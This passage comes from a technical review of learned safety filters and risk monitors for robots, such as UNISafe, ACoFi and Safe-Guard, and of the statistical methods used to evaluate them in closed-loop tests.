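where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. The remaining uncertainty is hard to compute, so the researchers train a simple linear classifier on the frozen encoder's output, calibrate its probabilities on held-out data, and use its average logarithmic error instead. No classifier can have a lower expected error than the true remaining uncertainty, which makes the result a lower bound on the mutual information. Dividing by H(Y) puts it on a scale from 0, for no information, to 1, for complete information.

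Mutual information is harder to inflate than accuracy. When failures are rare, a classifier that gives every frame the same low failure probability is highly accurate, but its mutual information is zero. In the hot-plate simulation, switching from colour to thermal images raised accuracy from 0.864 to 0.982 and normalised mutual information from 0.18 to 0.91.

A low value can also mean that the linear classifier failed to extract information that was there. The values for the wax task come from only four test recordings, so the difference between 0.22 and 0.15 is probably not meaningful.

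More importantly, the measure did not predict which filters would lift the pan. Training with thermal images left the mutual information as low as before but raised the lift rate from 15% to 100%. The measure missed this improvement because it covers only single observations, while the world model's latent state also carries information from earlier images and actions. By reconstructing thermal images, the model learned that wax over a hot plate gets hotter and that lifting the pan stops this, even if it could not infer the temperature from any single image. The model cannot recover everything this way because, as Mootz and colleagues note, a better encoder can keep information that another drops but cannot supply information that the observation lacks.

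Thermal training cut the model's false alarms in the imagined rollouts from 148 to 80 per 1,000 predictions and left the number of detected failures almost unchanged, at 84. These figures are correct only if the original paper's table swaps misses and false alarms for this model, which seems likely because otherwise its share of failures would differ from that of the other models.

Kim and colleagues explain the results by separating two abilities, detecting when to intervene and choosing what to do. Intervention timing tests the first. The filter with a thermal camera took over just before the wax reached the limit. Both filters that ran on colour images took over at widely varying temperatures, often much too early, because the images did not show how hot the wax was. Low mutual information correctly predicts this poor timing. Intervening early did not help the colour-only filter, because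 its fallback policy did not lift the pan. The filter trained with thermal data but run on colour images also timed its interventions poorly, but it had learned that lifting the pan was safer than leaving it in place, which was enough for it to choose the right action.

The lift rate tests this second ability well, but it is not a violation rate. The researchers ended a trial when the arm had lifted the pan safely or when the filter's own classifier detected a failure, so a false alarm could have ended some colour-only trials before the arm had time to lift. They also reported the best of several saved versions of each fallback policy, which may make all three lift rates somewhat too high. Neither choice is likely to explain a difference between three lifts and 20, especially since the imagined lifts show the same error directly.

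The harm from a poor fallback also depends on how often the robot would fail without it. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a study of language-model agents, considers interventions that rescue a share r of the runs that would have failed and disrupt a share d of those that would have succeeded. Intervening raises the success rate only if the original failure rate is above d/(r + d). If r is zero, intervening cannot raise the success rate, however accurate the alarm. On a question-answering test where the agents already succeeded in 57 to 70% of cases, no intervention helped.

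Bolla's robot experiments show how much of a filter's benefit can come from the fallback. The filter tested the policy's proposals in an exact copy of the simulator, so it made no prediction errors. But on one set of tabletop tasks, in 43% of the cases where the policy's first choice was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe, so even perfect predictions could not help the filter choose a safe one.

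The filter therefore also tried two simple motions, lifting the gripper and lifting it away from the nearest object. Removing them lowered the share of safe episodes by 5.8 percentage points on that set of tasks and 9.5 points on a longer set. When Bolla kept the two motions but removed the choice among the policy's other proposals, the share fell by only 0.8 and 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The simple motions worked this well partly because the filter could test each one in the exact simulator before the robot moved.

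## What happens when the world model behind the filter is wrong?

Bolla's filter could try each motion in an exact copy of the simulator, but a latent safety filter has only a learned world model. Its critic and fallback policy learn from that model's predictions, including its mistakes.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must stay out of a round area and a rectangular one, but no training recording shows it entering the rectangle. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the images showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A failure classifier would correctly label that place safe. Because the safety equation uses the value of the predicted next state, V can then be positive just in front of the rectangle, in which case the filter lets the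 car drive in.

The equation also takes a maximum over actions, which favours errors that overstate safety. Suppose failure is already unavoidable and all three of the car's actions have a true value of −0.1. The learned values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. Each value is right on average, but the highest of the three averages +0.07 and is positive about two times in three. The fallback policy picks the most overestimated action, and training passes the inflated value back to earlier states. An arm's fallback policy searches a continuous range of actions, so it has many more chances to pick an overestimated one.

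Researchers call this model exploitation. In Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), an agent learned to play a video game inside a learned model of the game. It found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the imagined monsters from shooting a single fireball, which would not work in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J be the total discounted reward a policy can expect. A learned model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

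J_true(π) > J_true(π′), but J_learned(π′) > J_learned(π)

The paper proves that in large sets of policies such a pair nearly always exists, unless the learned model ranks all policies in exactly their true order. The theorem applies to summed rewards and finitely many states. A safety value is the lowest margin along a path, not a sum, so the proof does not carry over directly. It also does not show that training will find a harmful pair.

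The harm appears in experiments. Seo and colleagues simulated an arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three and must leave the top block resting on the bottom one. One nominal policy, trained to imitate successful runs, failed in 44% of runs without a filter and in 51% with a plain latent safety filter, the design of Nakamura and colleagues. Seo and colleagues found that this filter overestimates the safety of unfamiliar actions and so proposes unsafe ones itself.

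### Treating disagreement as danger

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues propose, adds unfamiliar situations to the failure set. It uses an ensemble of five or ten small networks, which all learn to predict the next latent state from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Each outputs a probability distribution. With H as a measure of how spread out a distribution is, their disagreement about an action is

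u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

If an outcome is simply random, every network should give the same broad prediction, and u is zero. If each network confidently predicts something different, the average is much broader than any one prediction, and u is large. UNISafe then replaces the margin function l with

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold for disagreement. The new margin is negative when the classifier detects a failure or when u exceeds ε. The critic and fallback policy train on this margin, so the robot learns to avoid states that would force it into unfamiliar ones.

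Conformal calibration sets ε from familiar recordings. For a real arm playing Jenga, the researchers took the 90th percentile of the disagreement in each of 30 recordings and used the 28th lowest of those 30 numbers as ε. Like a threshold set from successful episodes, this calibration limits false alarms but not misses.

In a car task with few recordings of danger, UNISafe cut the share of unsafe states judged safe from 30% to 5%. Its fallback policy kept the car safe from 82% of 181 difficult starts, compared with 63% for the plain filter. Over all safe starts, the plain filter did slightly better, at 98% compared with 97%.

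| Nominal policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Incompletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | none | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | plain | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation | none | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation | plain | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

UNISafe had the fewest failures with both policies. But 28% of runs with the imitating policy left the task unfinished, versus 8% with the other. The filter and the task were the same, so the difference must come from how the nominal policy behaves around the filter.

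The researchers replayed 50 recordings in which the real Jenga tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of replays with the plain filter and 8% with UNISafe, even though they had raised the plain filter's threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 to offset its inflated values. Because all 50 recordings were failures, this test could not show how often either filter would spoil a good run.

A world model's prediction can be wrong even when its networks agree. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested the type of world model that UNISafe uses in four simulated movement tasks, starting 50-step imagined rollouts from unfamiliar states. Disagreement began high and soon fell to its normal level, while the gap between the predicted and true body positions kept growing. The model also predicted rewards that were too high. Its predictions seem to drift back towards situations that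 were common in training, where the networks agree. The jumping car may be another example of this. UNISafe scores each transition, so it has a chance to flag the jump, but low disagreement after the jump does not mean that the prediction is right.

### Adjusting the threshold during the run

A filter can also check its estimates against what happens next. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this with ACoFi, which adjusts the switching threshold and leaves the critic unchanged.

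Before the robot acts, the critic gives the action a value Q(z, a). One step later a new observation arrives, and the filter computes what that value should have been:

R = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), V(z′) }

This is the right-hand side of the discounted safety equation, with z′ now taken from the observation instead of the world model's prediction. The filter then does the following:

1. It records the overestimate, S = max{Q(z, a) − R, 0}.
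2. It sets an allowance q, the level that a share 1 − α_t of past overestimates stayed below.
3. It updates α_t to α_t + λ(α − err), where err is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded its allowance and 0 otherwise.
4. It runs the next nominal action only if Q(z, a) > q + γε + (1 − γ) l(z).

With a target α of 0.2 and a step size λ of 0.05, each error lowers α_t by 0.04 and makes the filter stricter, while each step without an error raises α_t by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five has an error. If the overestimate stays within q, the inequality in step 4 ensures that the next state's learned value is at least ε.

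This works without exchangeable data, but it guarantees only the average error rate over time. With these settings, that average is guaranteed to be within 17 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.7 points after 1,000, and a robot can have an accident well before then.

The ACoFi experiments used a simulated car and CarGoal, the driving task from the study of pretrained backbones. The table gives averages per run. Each run lasted about 600 steps for the car and 1,000 for CarGoal.

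| | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, normal motion: steps with too low a value | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Car, random speed and steering errors: steps with too low a value | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal: steps with too low a value | 287 | 140 | 20 to 54 |
| CarGoal: goals reached | 5.92 | 1.16 | 0.80 to 1.32 |

The ranges for CarGoal come from different settings of α. Most of the lost goals result from using a filter at all, rather than from adapting its threshold.

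The "value" in the table is the learned value that the filter uses, not a record of collisions. If the critic assigns too high a value to a dangerous state, the filter may let the car enter it, and the count will omit that state. The results show that ACoFi keeps the learned value higher but not that it prevents more collisions, a distinction that matters most when the critic is wrong.

### Searching for danger near the prediction

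Cao and Bansal compare latent states instead of values. At each step, the world model predicts a latent state ẑ_t, and the encoder then infers z_t from the new observation. The distance between them is the prediction error:

e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖

The filter feeds these errors into the same updating rule as ACoFi, which gives a radius q. It then looks for the lowest value within that radius of the next predicted state:

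V̄ = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑ_{t+1}‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

V̄ replaces V in the usual switching rule. Suppose the predicted next state has a value of 0.30, the threshold is 0.15, and V falls by 0.1 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.5, V̄ is 0.25 and the filter allows the action. If recent errors have raised the radius to 2.0, V̄ is 0.10 and the filter overrides the same action.

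The cap q_max comes from errors in held-out recordings and keeps the search out of meaningless latent states. The filter starts each run at the cap because it has no errors to learn from yet. The search raises computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

The method's formal guarantee is loose. With the settings of the hardware test, there is at least a 75% chance that, after 100 steps, the error has exceeded the radius on no more than 62% of them (45% plus the same 17 percentage points). The guarantee also requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs. The radius accounts for error only in the next state, and V is still computed as if the world model were right about every later step. The filter can respond to an error only once it shows up in the observations, so a hazard that the sensors miss does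 not change the radius.

Straight-line distance in latent space may be a poor measure of what can actually happen. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, trained filters for a car whose steering randomly reverses. Each filter was trained against the worst next state within a set of possible ones. The filter misclassified 79% of safe states as unsafe when straight-line distance defined the set, compared with 4% when the set was based on the world model's probabilities. The same flaw should do less damage in Cao and Bansal's filter, which assumes the worst case for one step, whereas these filters assumed it at every future step.

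### A slippery patch, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with the plain latent filter, UNISafe and ACoFi. In the simplest test, a simulated car drives onto a slippery patch where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in any training recording. For the car in the first section, the same increase in speed would widen the tightest turning circle from 0.8 to 1.2 m and move the point of no return from 1.02 to 1.20 m from the obstacle's centre. A filter that waits until the car is 1.05 m from the centre would then act 15 cm too late.

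In the run that Cao and Bansal show, the car crashed under every filter except theirs. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the collision. Its networks had all been trained on recordings at normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction and disagreed no more inside the patch than outside it. ACoFi's overestimate stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch, because the same critic rated both the action and its outcome. The latent prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time. This run illustrates how the signals differ but does not establish a success rate.

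In the next test, a closed-loop simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, using a nominal policy trained by imitation. With no added disturbance, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. They then made the world model less accurate, either by changing the time step it assumed or by giving it observations up to four steps old. With the less accurate model, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it left the task incomplete in many runs because its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold and the fallback policy kept taking over, which stalled the arm. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate, although its incomplete runs also increased because the nominal policy had never learned to resume the task after an interruption.

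The same kind of score was too low for the car and too high for the arm. Cao and Bansal suspect that the arm's richer images and contacts make the networks disagree more often.

In the hardware test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each of the four filters under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Failed throws rescued |
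|---|---|
| Ordinary throws | many, with every filter |
| Sudden, forceful throws | many with UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter, few with the other two |
| Observations ten steps old (about 0.7 seconds) | at least twice as many with Cao and Bansal's filter as with any other |

UNISafe flagged the forceful throw as an unfamiliar action and intervened. When the observations were out of date, its unfamiliarity score stayed low, probably because each image still looked normal.

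### Stalling in simulation, rescues in replays

UNISafe looks overcautious in the vase test and useful in the tomato test. Cao and Bansal attribute this to the hardware runs being replays, in which UNISafe did not undergo the persistent shift into unfamiliar states, or the stalling, that they saw in simulation.

A replay closes the loop through the filter but not through the nominal policy, because at each step it proposes the action recorded for that step, wherever the robot is.

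This could well affect stalling. If the filter pulls the arm back from the vase, a live policy still sees the vase in its way and may reach for the same spot again, which triggers another override. The arm may also end up in a pose the policy never saw in training, and the policy may then propose an unusual action that takes the arm further from familiar states. UNISafe can then keep overriding until time runs out. In a replayed throw, the dangerous commands end after a few steps whether or not the arm carried them out, and the recording ends soon after. UNISafe's incompletions on the block task rose from 8% to 28% when only the nominal policy changed, which supports this account.

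Replaying recorded commands can itself cause problems. If the commands are small movements relative to the current pose, as in many arm tasks, an override that shifts the gripper by 3 cm leaves it 3 cm off for the rest of the recording. A command that once closed the gripper on a block may now push the block over, whereas a live policy could correct for the shift.

Cao and Bansal did not test their explanation by changing only the source of the nominal actions. The vase and tomato tests also differ in several other ways:

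- one is a simulation of careful placing, the other a quick throw by a real arm;
- the world models learned from 3,000 and 500 recordings;
- the delays were at most four steps in one and ten in the other, and only the tomato test had forceful throws;
- the filters used different thresholds and calibration settings.

The scoring also differs, because the vase test counts incomplete runs separately. In the tomato test, a run fails if the tomato lands outside the bin, so an arm that freezes with the tomato still in the dustpan has not failed. If such runs count as rescues, stalling would improve UNISafe's score on the failed throws. Stalling would be visible as a problem only on the successful throws, where the filter would have spoiled a good run.

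Seo and Bajcsy come closer to a controlled comparison, although they did not include UNISafe. In their simulation, a robot arm tilts one block so that another slides off it onto a third. They ran the same filters with live policies and with replays of 100 successful human demonstrations, each under 20 settings of weight, friction and bounciness. Their own filter, LUCID, guards against the worst plausible next state, while an overcautious version also guards against implausible ones. In the table, incompletions are runs that neither succeeded nor failed.

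| Filter | Nominal actions | Success | Failure | Incompletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | live imitation policy | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| None | replay | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| LUCID | live imitation policy | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| LUCID | replay | 34% | 11% | 55% |
| Overcautious version | live imitation policy | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Overcautious version | replay | 5% | 6% | 89% |

Here replays did not prevent stalling. The overcautious filter left 89% of runs unfinished both in replays and with the live policy, and LUCID left far more unfinished in replays. A likely reason is that a live policy can try again after an override, while a recording continues with the same actions. The comparison is imperfect because the human demonstrations differ from the policy's own behaviour and a fifth of the replays timed out even without a filter. Still, the results make it unlikely that replays generally prevent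 stalling under a cautious filter.

As on CarGoal, the less useful filter would look better if only failures were counted. With the overcautious version, 90 of the 100 demonstrations had no failure under any of the 20 settings, compared with 77 with LUCID.

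## How can a closed-loop test show what the safety component contributed?

Comparing violation rates with and without a filter shows whether the whole system became safer, but not how much of the improvement came from recognising danger. A filter that interrupted the robot at random every few seconds could also reduce violations, because the robot would get less done and have fewer chances to hit something. Even when a filter is good, the logs don't show whether the actions it overrode would have caused a failure, because those actions never ran.

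Shan and colleagues addressed both problems in their tests of Safe-Guard, the risk detector in *WAtcher*. The nominal policy proposes a chunk of 16 commands, which takes about a second to run, and its own video model predicts an image of the outcome. Safe-Guard gives a risk score to each command and to the chunk as a whole, then uses the highest of the 17 scores. The whole-chunk score is for hazards that no single command reveals, such as a slow slip. If the highest score reaches the threshold, the robot rejects the chunk and moves back towards where the last accepted chunk began, and the policy proposes a new one. In simulation, the robot stops after three rejections in a row.

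### Monitors that reject equally often

The main closed-loop test used four simulated tasks for a two-armed robot: ranking blocks by size, passing an object from one hand to the other, hanging a mug and stacking two blocks. A trial counts as hazardous if the simulator records at least one harmful event, such as an unintended contact or a dropped object. The table gives the results for scenes with randomised surroundings. Every row uses the same seeds and 20 trials per task.

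| Added to the policy | Hazardous trials | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5% (22 of 80) | 78.8% |
| Random rejection | 25.0% (20 of 80) | 77.5% |
| Monitor modelled on *ContactGuard* | 15.0% (12 of 80) | 81.3% |
| Safe-Guard | 10.0% (8 of 80) | 82.5% |
| Perfect detector | 3.8% (3 of 80) | 85.0% |

Random rejection tests whether retreating helps by itself. It rejects each chunk with a probability of 5.4%, the same rate as Safe-Guard, and triggers the same retreat. A trial has about 24 chunks, so both methods retreat about 1.3 times per trial. Random rejection had two fewer hazardous trials than the policy alone, while Safe-Guard had 14 fewer. Most of Safe-Guard's benefit must therefore come from which chunks it rejects.

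The rival monitor also rejects 5.4% of chunks. Without matched rejection rates, the comparison would depend heavily on the thresholds, because the same detector can look safer just by interrupting more often. When Shan and colleagues lowered Safe-Guard's threshold from 0.60 to 0.30, hazardous trials fell from 12.5% to 5.6% across clean and randomised scenes, but rejections rose from 3.1% to 9.8% of chunks and retreat time rose from 1.0 to 3.2 seconds per trial.

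Random rejection is still a fairly weak baseline, because it spreads its retreats evenly over the tasks. Safe-Guard rejected most often in mug hanging, which also had the most hazards. A detector given only the name of the running task could have done the same. Random rejection at each task's own rate would be a harder test.

The perfect detector rejects exactly the chunks that would cause a hazard. Its result is the most that improved detection could achieve with the same policy and retreat. Perfect detection removed 19 of the 22 hazardous trials, and Safe-Guard achieved about three quarters of that reduction.

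Shan and colleagues then ran 100 paired trials on each of the same four tasks, using a version of Safe-Guard retrained from scratch on more data. Safe-Guard reduced hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8%, and the rival monitor reduced them to 15.3%. The researchers had set the rival's threshold on separate calibration trials, and the two monitors' rejection rates were 7.2% and 7.1%. Without the predicted images, Safe-Guard left 16.8% of trials hazardous, so the predictions account for a good part of its benefit. Two more versions trained with other random seeds left 11.5% and 11.8% of trials hazardous, so the result does not depend on a single training run.

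Safe-Guard's advantage also held with a different nominal policy, where the share of hazardous trials fell from 25.8% to 11.3% with Safe-Guard and to 16.0% with the rival. The advantage was smaller on four tasks missing from both monitors' training data, where the rate fell from 29.8% to 17.3% with Safe-Guard and to 21.0% with the rival.

Counting hazards by type shows which ones a monitor can detect. Shan and colleagues also tested a collision check that was given the exact shape of every object in the simulator. At a matched rejection rate, it cut the trials that began with a harmful contact from 52 to 11, but those that began with an object slipping or falling only from 56 to 49, because exact geometry can't be used to predict whether the arm's grip will hold. The original version of Safe-Guard reduced these counts to 14 and 25, respectively.

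### Running the rejected actions afterwards

Shan and colleagues tested what the rejected chunks would have done by restoring the simulator to its state just before each proposal and running the chunk with no filter. They did the same for accepted chunks. They also restored the same state and kept the robot still. If the hazard happened anyway, the chunk had not caused it. Unlike the replays described in the previous section, which can make a filter look better than it is, each of these replays covers one chunk and runs without a filter.

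In 400 trials with the original version of Safe-Guard, the policy proposed 9,936 chunks, of which 178 were hazardous. Safe-Guard rejected 146 of the hazardous chunks (82.0%) and 520 of the 9,758 safe ones (5.3%). The rival monitor had almost the same false-alarm rate, rejecting 5.4% of safe chunks, but it rejected fewer of the hazardous ones (69.9%).

The replays also show why the number of interventions is a poor measure of accidents prevented. Nearly four in five of Safe-Guard's 666 rejections were false alarms. In the earlier, smaller test, each false alarm caused a retreat of about 1.4 seconds, and task success did not fall. Retreating from a harmless action could be much more disruptive in other tasks.

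Replaying one chunk cannot show how the whole trial would have ended, because the policy might have caused a different hazard a moment later or made no further mistakes. Running the policy alone from the same seed covers the whole trial, but that run differs from the run with the safety component from the first override onwards. Shan and colleagues needed the replays to judge individual decisions and the policy-only runs to judge the outcome.

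The retrained version of Safe-Guard, with a threshold of 0.35, detected 92.5% of hazards in a blind set of 1,352 recorded examples from new scenes. With the same threshold, it caught 79.3% of hazardous proposals in closed-loop trials, a drop of 13.2 percentage points. The 82.0% comes from the original version with a threshold of 0.40, so comparing it with the 92.5% would understate the drop as 10.5 points.

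Its false-alarm rate fell too, from 8.1% to 5.8%, so part of the drop may be because the network gave lower risk scores in general. The hazards also differed, coming from deliberately altered expert movements in eight tasks in the blind set and from the policy's own mistakes in four tasks in the closed-loop trials.

### Detector errors and recovery errors

The perfect detector still left three hazardous trials in 80 because it checks only what happens while a chunk is running. If the robot sets a block down badly and the block topples after the chunk ends, the detector has already accepted the chunk that caused the problem. A perfect safety value function would not have this gap because it accounts for all later steps.

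Shan and colleagues used replays to find the cause of the first hazard in each hazardous trial. The table covers the 400 trials with the original version of Safe-Guard.

| Cause of the first hazard | Safe-Guard | Monitor modelled on *ContactGuard* |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor accepted a hazardous chunk | 22 | 44 |
| An earlier accepted chunk led to it | 12 | 14 |
| It began during a retreat or stop | 2 | 1 |
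| Unclear | 3 | 3 |
| All hazardous trials | 39 | 62 |

The detector errors in the first row account for almost the entire difference between the monitors. Hazards that began during recovery, shown in the third row, were rare. But a recovery can also fail by bringing the robot back to the same problem. After a retreat, the policy often proposed a similar chunk again, and the 178 hazardous proposals came from only 105 trials. Each repeated proposal is another one the detector could miss. A retreat that led the policy to try something else could therefore prevent hazards even with the same detector.

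To measure the effect of recovery, researchers can keep the trigger fixed and change what happens after it. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for task success rather than safety in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* Their monitor detects when a simulated arm has stalled, and a learned controller then takes over for 40 steps. This raised success on a block-hammering task by 13.5 percentage points. Replacing the learned controller with a scripted retreat to an earlier arm position gave 14.9 points, and also replacing the monitor with a timer gave 15.3. Pausing the arm changed success by less than two points. The retreat helped, but the researchers could not detect any added benefit from the learned parts. On the three other tasks, neither the learned controller nor the scripted retreat had a detectable benefit.

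Sheng and colleagues also measured how often a failed episode would succeed by luck. Of the episodes that failed without the learned controller, 63.5% succeeded from the same seed with it. But the policy chooses its actions partly at random, and 43.2% succeeded when the researchers ran it again without the controller, so luck may account for about two thirds of the apparent rescues.

Luck also turns successes into failures. The trade-off is the same as between rescued and disrupted runs in the study of language-model agents described earlier. Without help, the policy succeeded in 54% of episodes. The learned controller turned 63.5% of the failures into successes and 29.1% of the successes into failures, for a net change of 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54, or 13.5 points. Simply rerunning the policy without help gives 0.432 × 0.46 − 0.368 × 0.54, which is zero. Luck can therefore inflate the number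 of "rescued" episodes without inflating the expected net change. The same reasoning supports the fall from 27.0% to 10.8% in Shan and colleagues' trials, but it does not show which trials Safe-Guard saved.

Fixing the policy's random numbers makes the two runs in each pair more alike. When Sheng and colleagues fixed them, all three repeats of each of 100 seeds ended the same way. Without this, about 60% of seeds gave mixed results. But after the first override, the same random numbers apply to a robot in a different state, so some random variation remains.

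### How many runs are enough?

In the block-lifting test, violations occurred in 18 of 50 runs without the latent safety filter and 10 of 50 with it. The interval formulas in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) give 95% intervals of 24 to 50% without the filter and 11 to 33% with it, and −2 to +32 percentage points for the reduction. The filter probably helped, but these totals are compatible with no effect. A study would need about 120 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

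Pairing can reduce that number. If both conditions use the same 50 starts, McNemar's test ignores the starts where the outcomes agree. Let b be the number of starts where only the unfiltered robot fails, and c the number where only the filtered robot fails. If the filter has no effect, each of these starts is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. When b is larger than c, the two-sided p-value is

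p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) applies this formula to real-robot trials with fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation to larger numbers. All four rows below fit the totals of 18 and 10 violations.

| Only the unfiltered robot fails | Only the filtered robot fails | p-value |
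|---|---|---|
| 8 starts | 0 starts | 0.008 |
| 10 starts | 2 starts | 0.039 |
| 11 starts | 3 starts | 0.057 |
| 18 starts | 10 starts | 0.19 |

The result is significant at the usual 5% level only if the filter causes a failure in at most two starts that would otherwise have been safe. Readers can't see this number if a study publishes only totals. Jiang and colleagues examined claims of record scores on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, and could prove significance from the published totals for only 19.8% of the claims.

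The same check applies to the *WAtcher* results. In the 400 paired trials, the fall from 108 to 43 hazardous trials is significant however the trials pair up. The gap between Safe-Guard's 43 and the rival's 61 is significant only if at least 15 trials were hazardous with both monitors. That is likely, since some scenes are harder than others, but the totals do not prove it. In the 80-trial test, no pairing could make the gap between eight and 12 significant.

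A test with no failures also leaves doubt about the true failure rate and about whether the filter contributed. After 50 runs without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, as *Physical AI* notes. A system with that failure rate would still complete 50 runs without a failure one time in twenty. Even with no filter, a nominal policy that fails in 5% of runs has an 8% chance of completing 50 without a failure.

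*CORE-RL* (2026) describes how to calculate the upper limit on the failure rate when some runs fail. One failure in 50 runs raises the limit to 9.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs with no failures, or 473 runs with one failure.

Tests on real robots usually have only 10 to 60 runs per setting, according to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a protocol with 50 runs per policy and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. By its calculation, measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs.

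If researchers keep adding runs until a promising result becomes significant, an ordinary test produces too many false positives, because each extra look at the data is another chance for random variation to appear significant. Sequential tests allow repeated looks. STEP, a sequential test by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, fixes the maximum number of runs and the tolerated error rate in advance. After each pair of runs, it either identifies the better system or continues to the next pair. It needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier sequential tests.

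Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to graded outcomes with a method called N-SCORE. Each run gets a score r between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a safe run and 0 for a violation. The evidence starts at 1, and each pair of runs multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r_filter − r_policy)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets before seeing the pair. If the filter does not help, this factor is at most 1 on average, so the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as it does. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the filtered run is safe multiplies the evidence by 1.5. Eight such pairs and none in the other direction bring it to 25.6, which is enough to stop. N-SCORE adjusts ξ as results come in, and it needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed sample size. Researchers who want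 to compare more than two systems can use sequential ranking, the subject of *AnyRank* (2026).

All these calculations assume independent runs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns that when a robot does several jobs in one run, each job depends on the state the previous one left, so the run is the unit to count. For the same reason, the 178 hazardous proposals in Shan and colleagues' trials are not 178 independent tests of Safe-Guard. Sheng and colleagues handle such dependence by resampling whole seeds, with all their repeats, when they calculate intervals.

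On hardware, conditions can also change between sessions. *Mulligan* (2026) reports that a policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, then in none of eight from identical starts after an unrelated change to the lab. The paper's protocol therefore alternates between policies within a session and hides from the operator which one is running.

Shan and colleagues took similar precautions when they staged hazards for a real arm, such as a bottle in its path. They ran the main conditions in random order for each layout, and two observers judged the hazards without knowing the condition. Hazards fell from 43 of 60 runs to six with Safe-Guard. They occurred in 11 runs with the rival monitor, but the researchers tested it after the main conditions, so a change in the lab could have affected the comparison. The difference of five runs would also not be statistically significant, however the runs were paired.

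### What to report

A closed-loop test should report how many runs succeeded without a violation, as well as the separate success and violation rates, because a robot can finish its task and still cause damage. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeVLA-Bench* that 15 policies with success rates above 90% broke a safety rule in 18 to 28% of runs. The published totals for the 400 paired *WAtcher* trials don't include this joint count, so the number of successful, hazard-free trials could be anywhere from 206 to 292 with the policy alone and from 282 to 325 with Safe-Guard.

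The severity of contact matters too. Fan and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no rule with a limit of 200 newtons treats a 201-newton contact the same as a 500-newton impact. Their severity score rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at twice the limit, so the first contact scores 0.005 and the second scores 1. Shan and colleagues use a much lower contact limit, equivalent to an average force of 1.25 newtons over one four-millisecond simulation step, so their hazard counts include light grazes as well as serious collisions.

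The table lists what a report on a closed-loop filter test should state, with the 400 paired trials of the retrained Safe-Guard as an example.

| What to state | Example from *WAtcher* |
|---|---|
| Nominal policy, and results with a second one | The built-in policy; a separate run used Fast-WAM-Joint |
| Starting states | 100 randomised scenes for each of four tasks, with the same seeds for every monitor |
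| How the researchers chose the threshold | 0.35, chosen on 376 separate recorded examples; rivals matched on calibration trials |
| Intervention rate | 7.2% of chunks |
| Violations, by type | 43 trials: 15 began with a contact, 28 with a loss of support |
| Success | 81.3% |
| Incompletion without a violation | Not given separately |
| Severity | Not given |

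## Can tests on recorded data predict closed-loop safety?

Tests on recorded data can partly predict what happens when a filter takes control, but in published comparisons they have not been reliable enough to replace closed-loop tests. A reliable substitute would save a lot of work, because a closed-loop test can take hundreds of runs and must be repeated after every change to the filter. The results so far are mixed. The two monitors in the *WAtcher* tests ranked in the same order on recorded data and in closed-loop control, but the backbones with the best failure classifiers often did not produce the safest filters.

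### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

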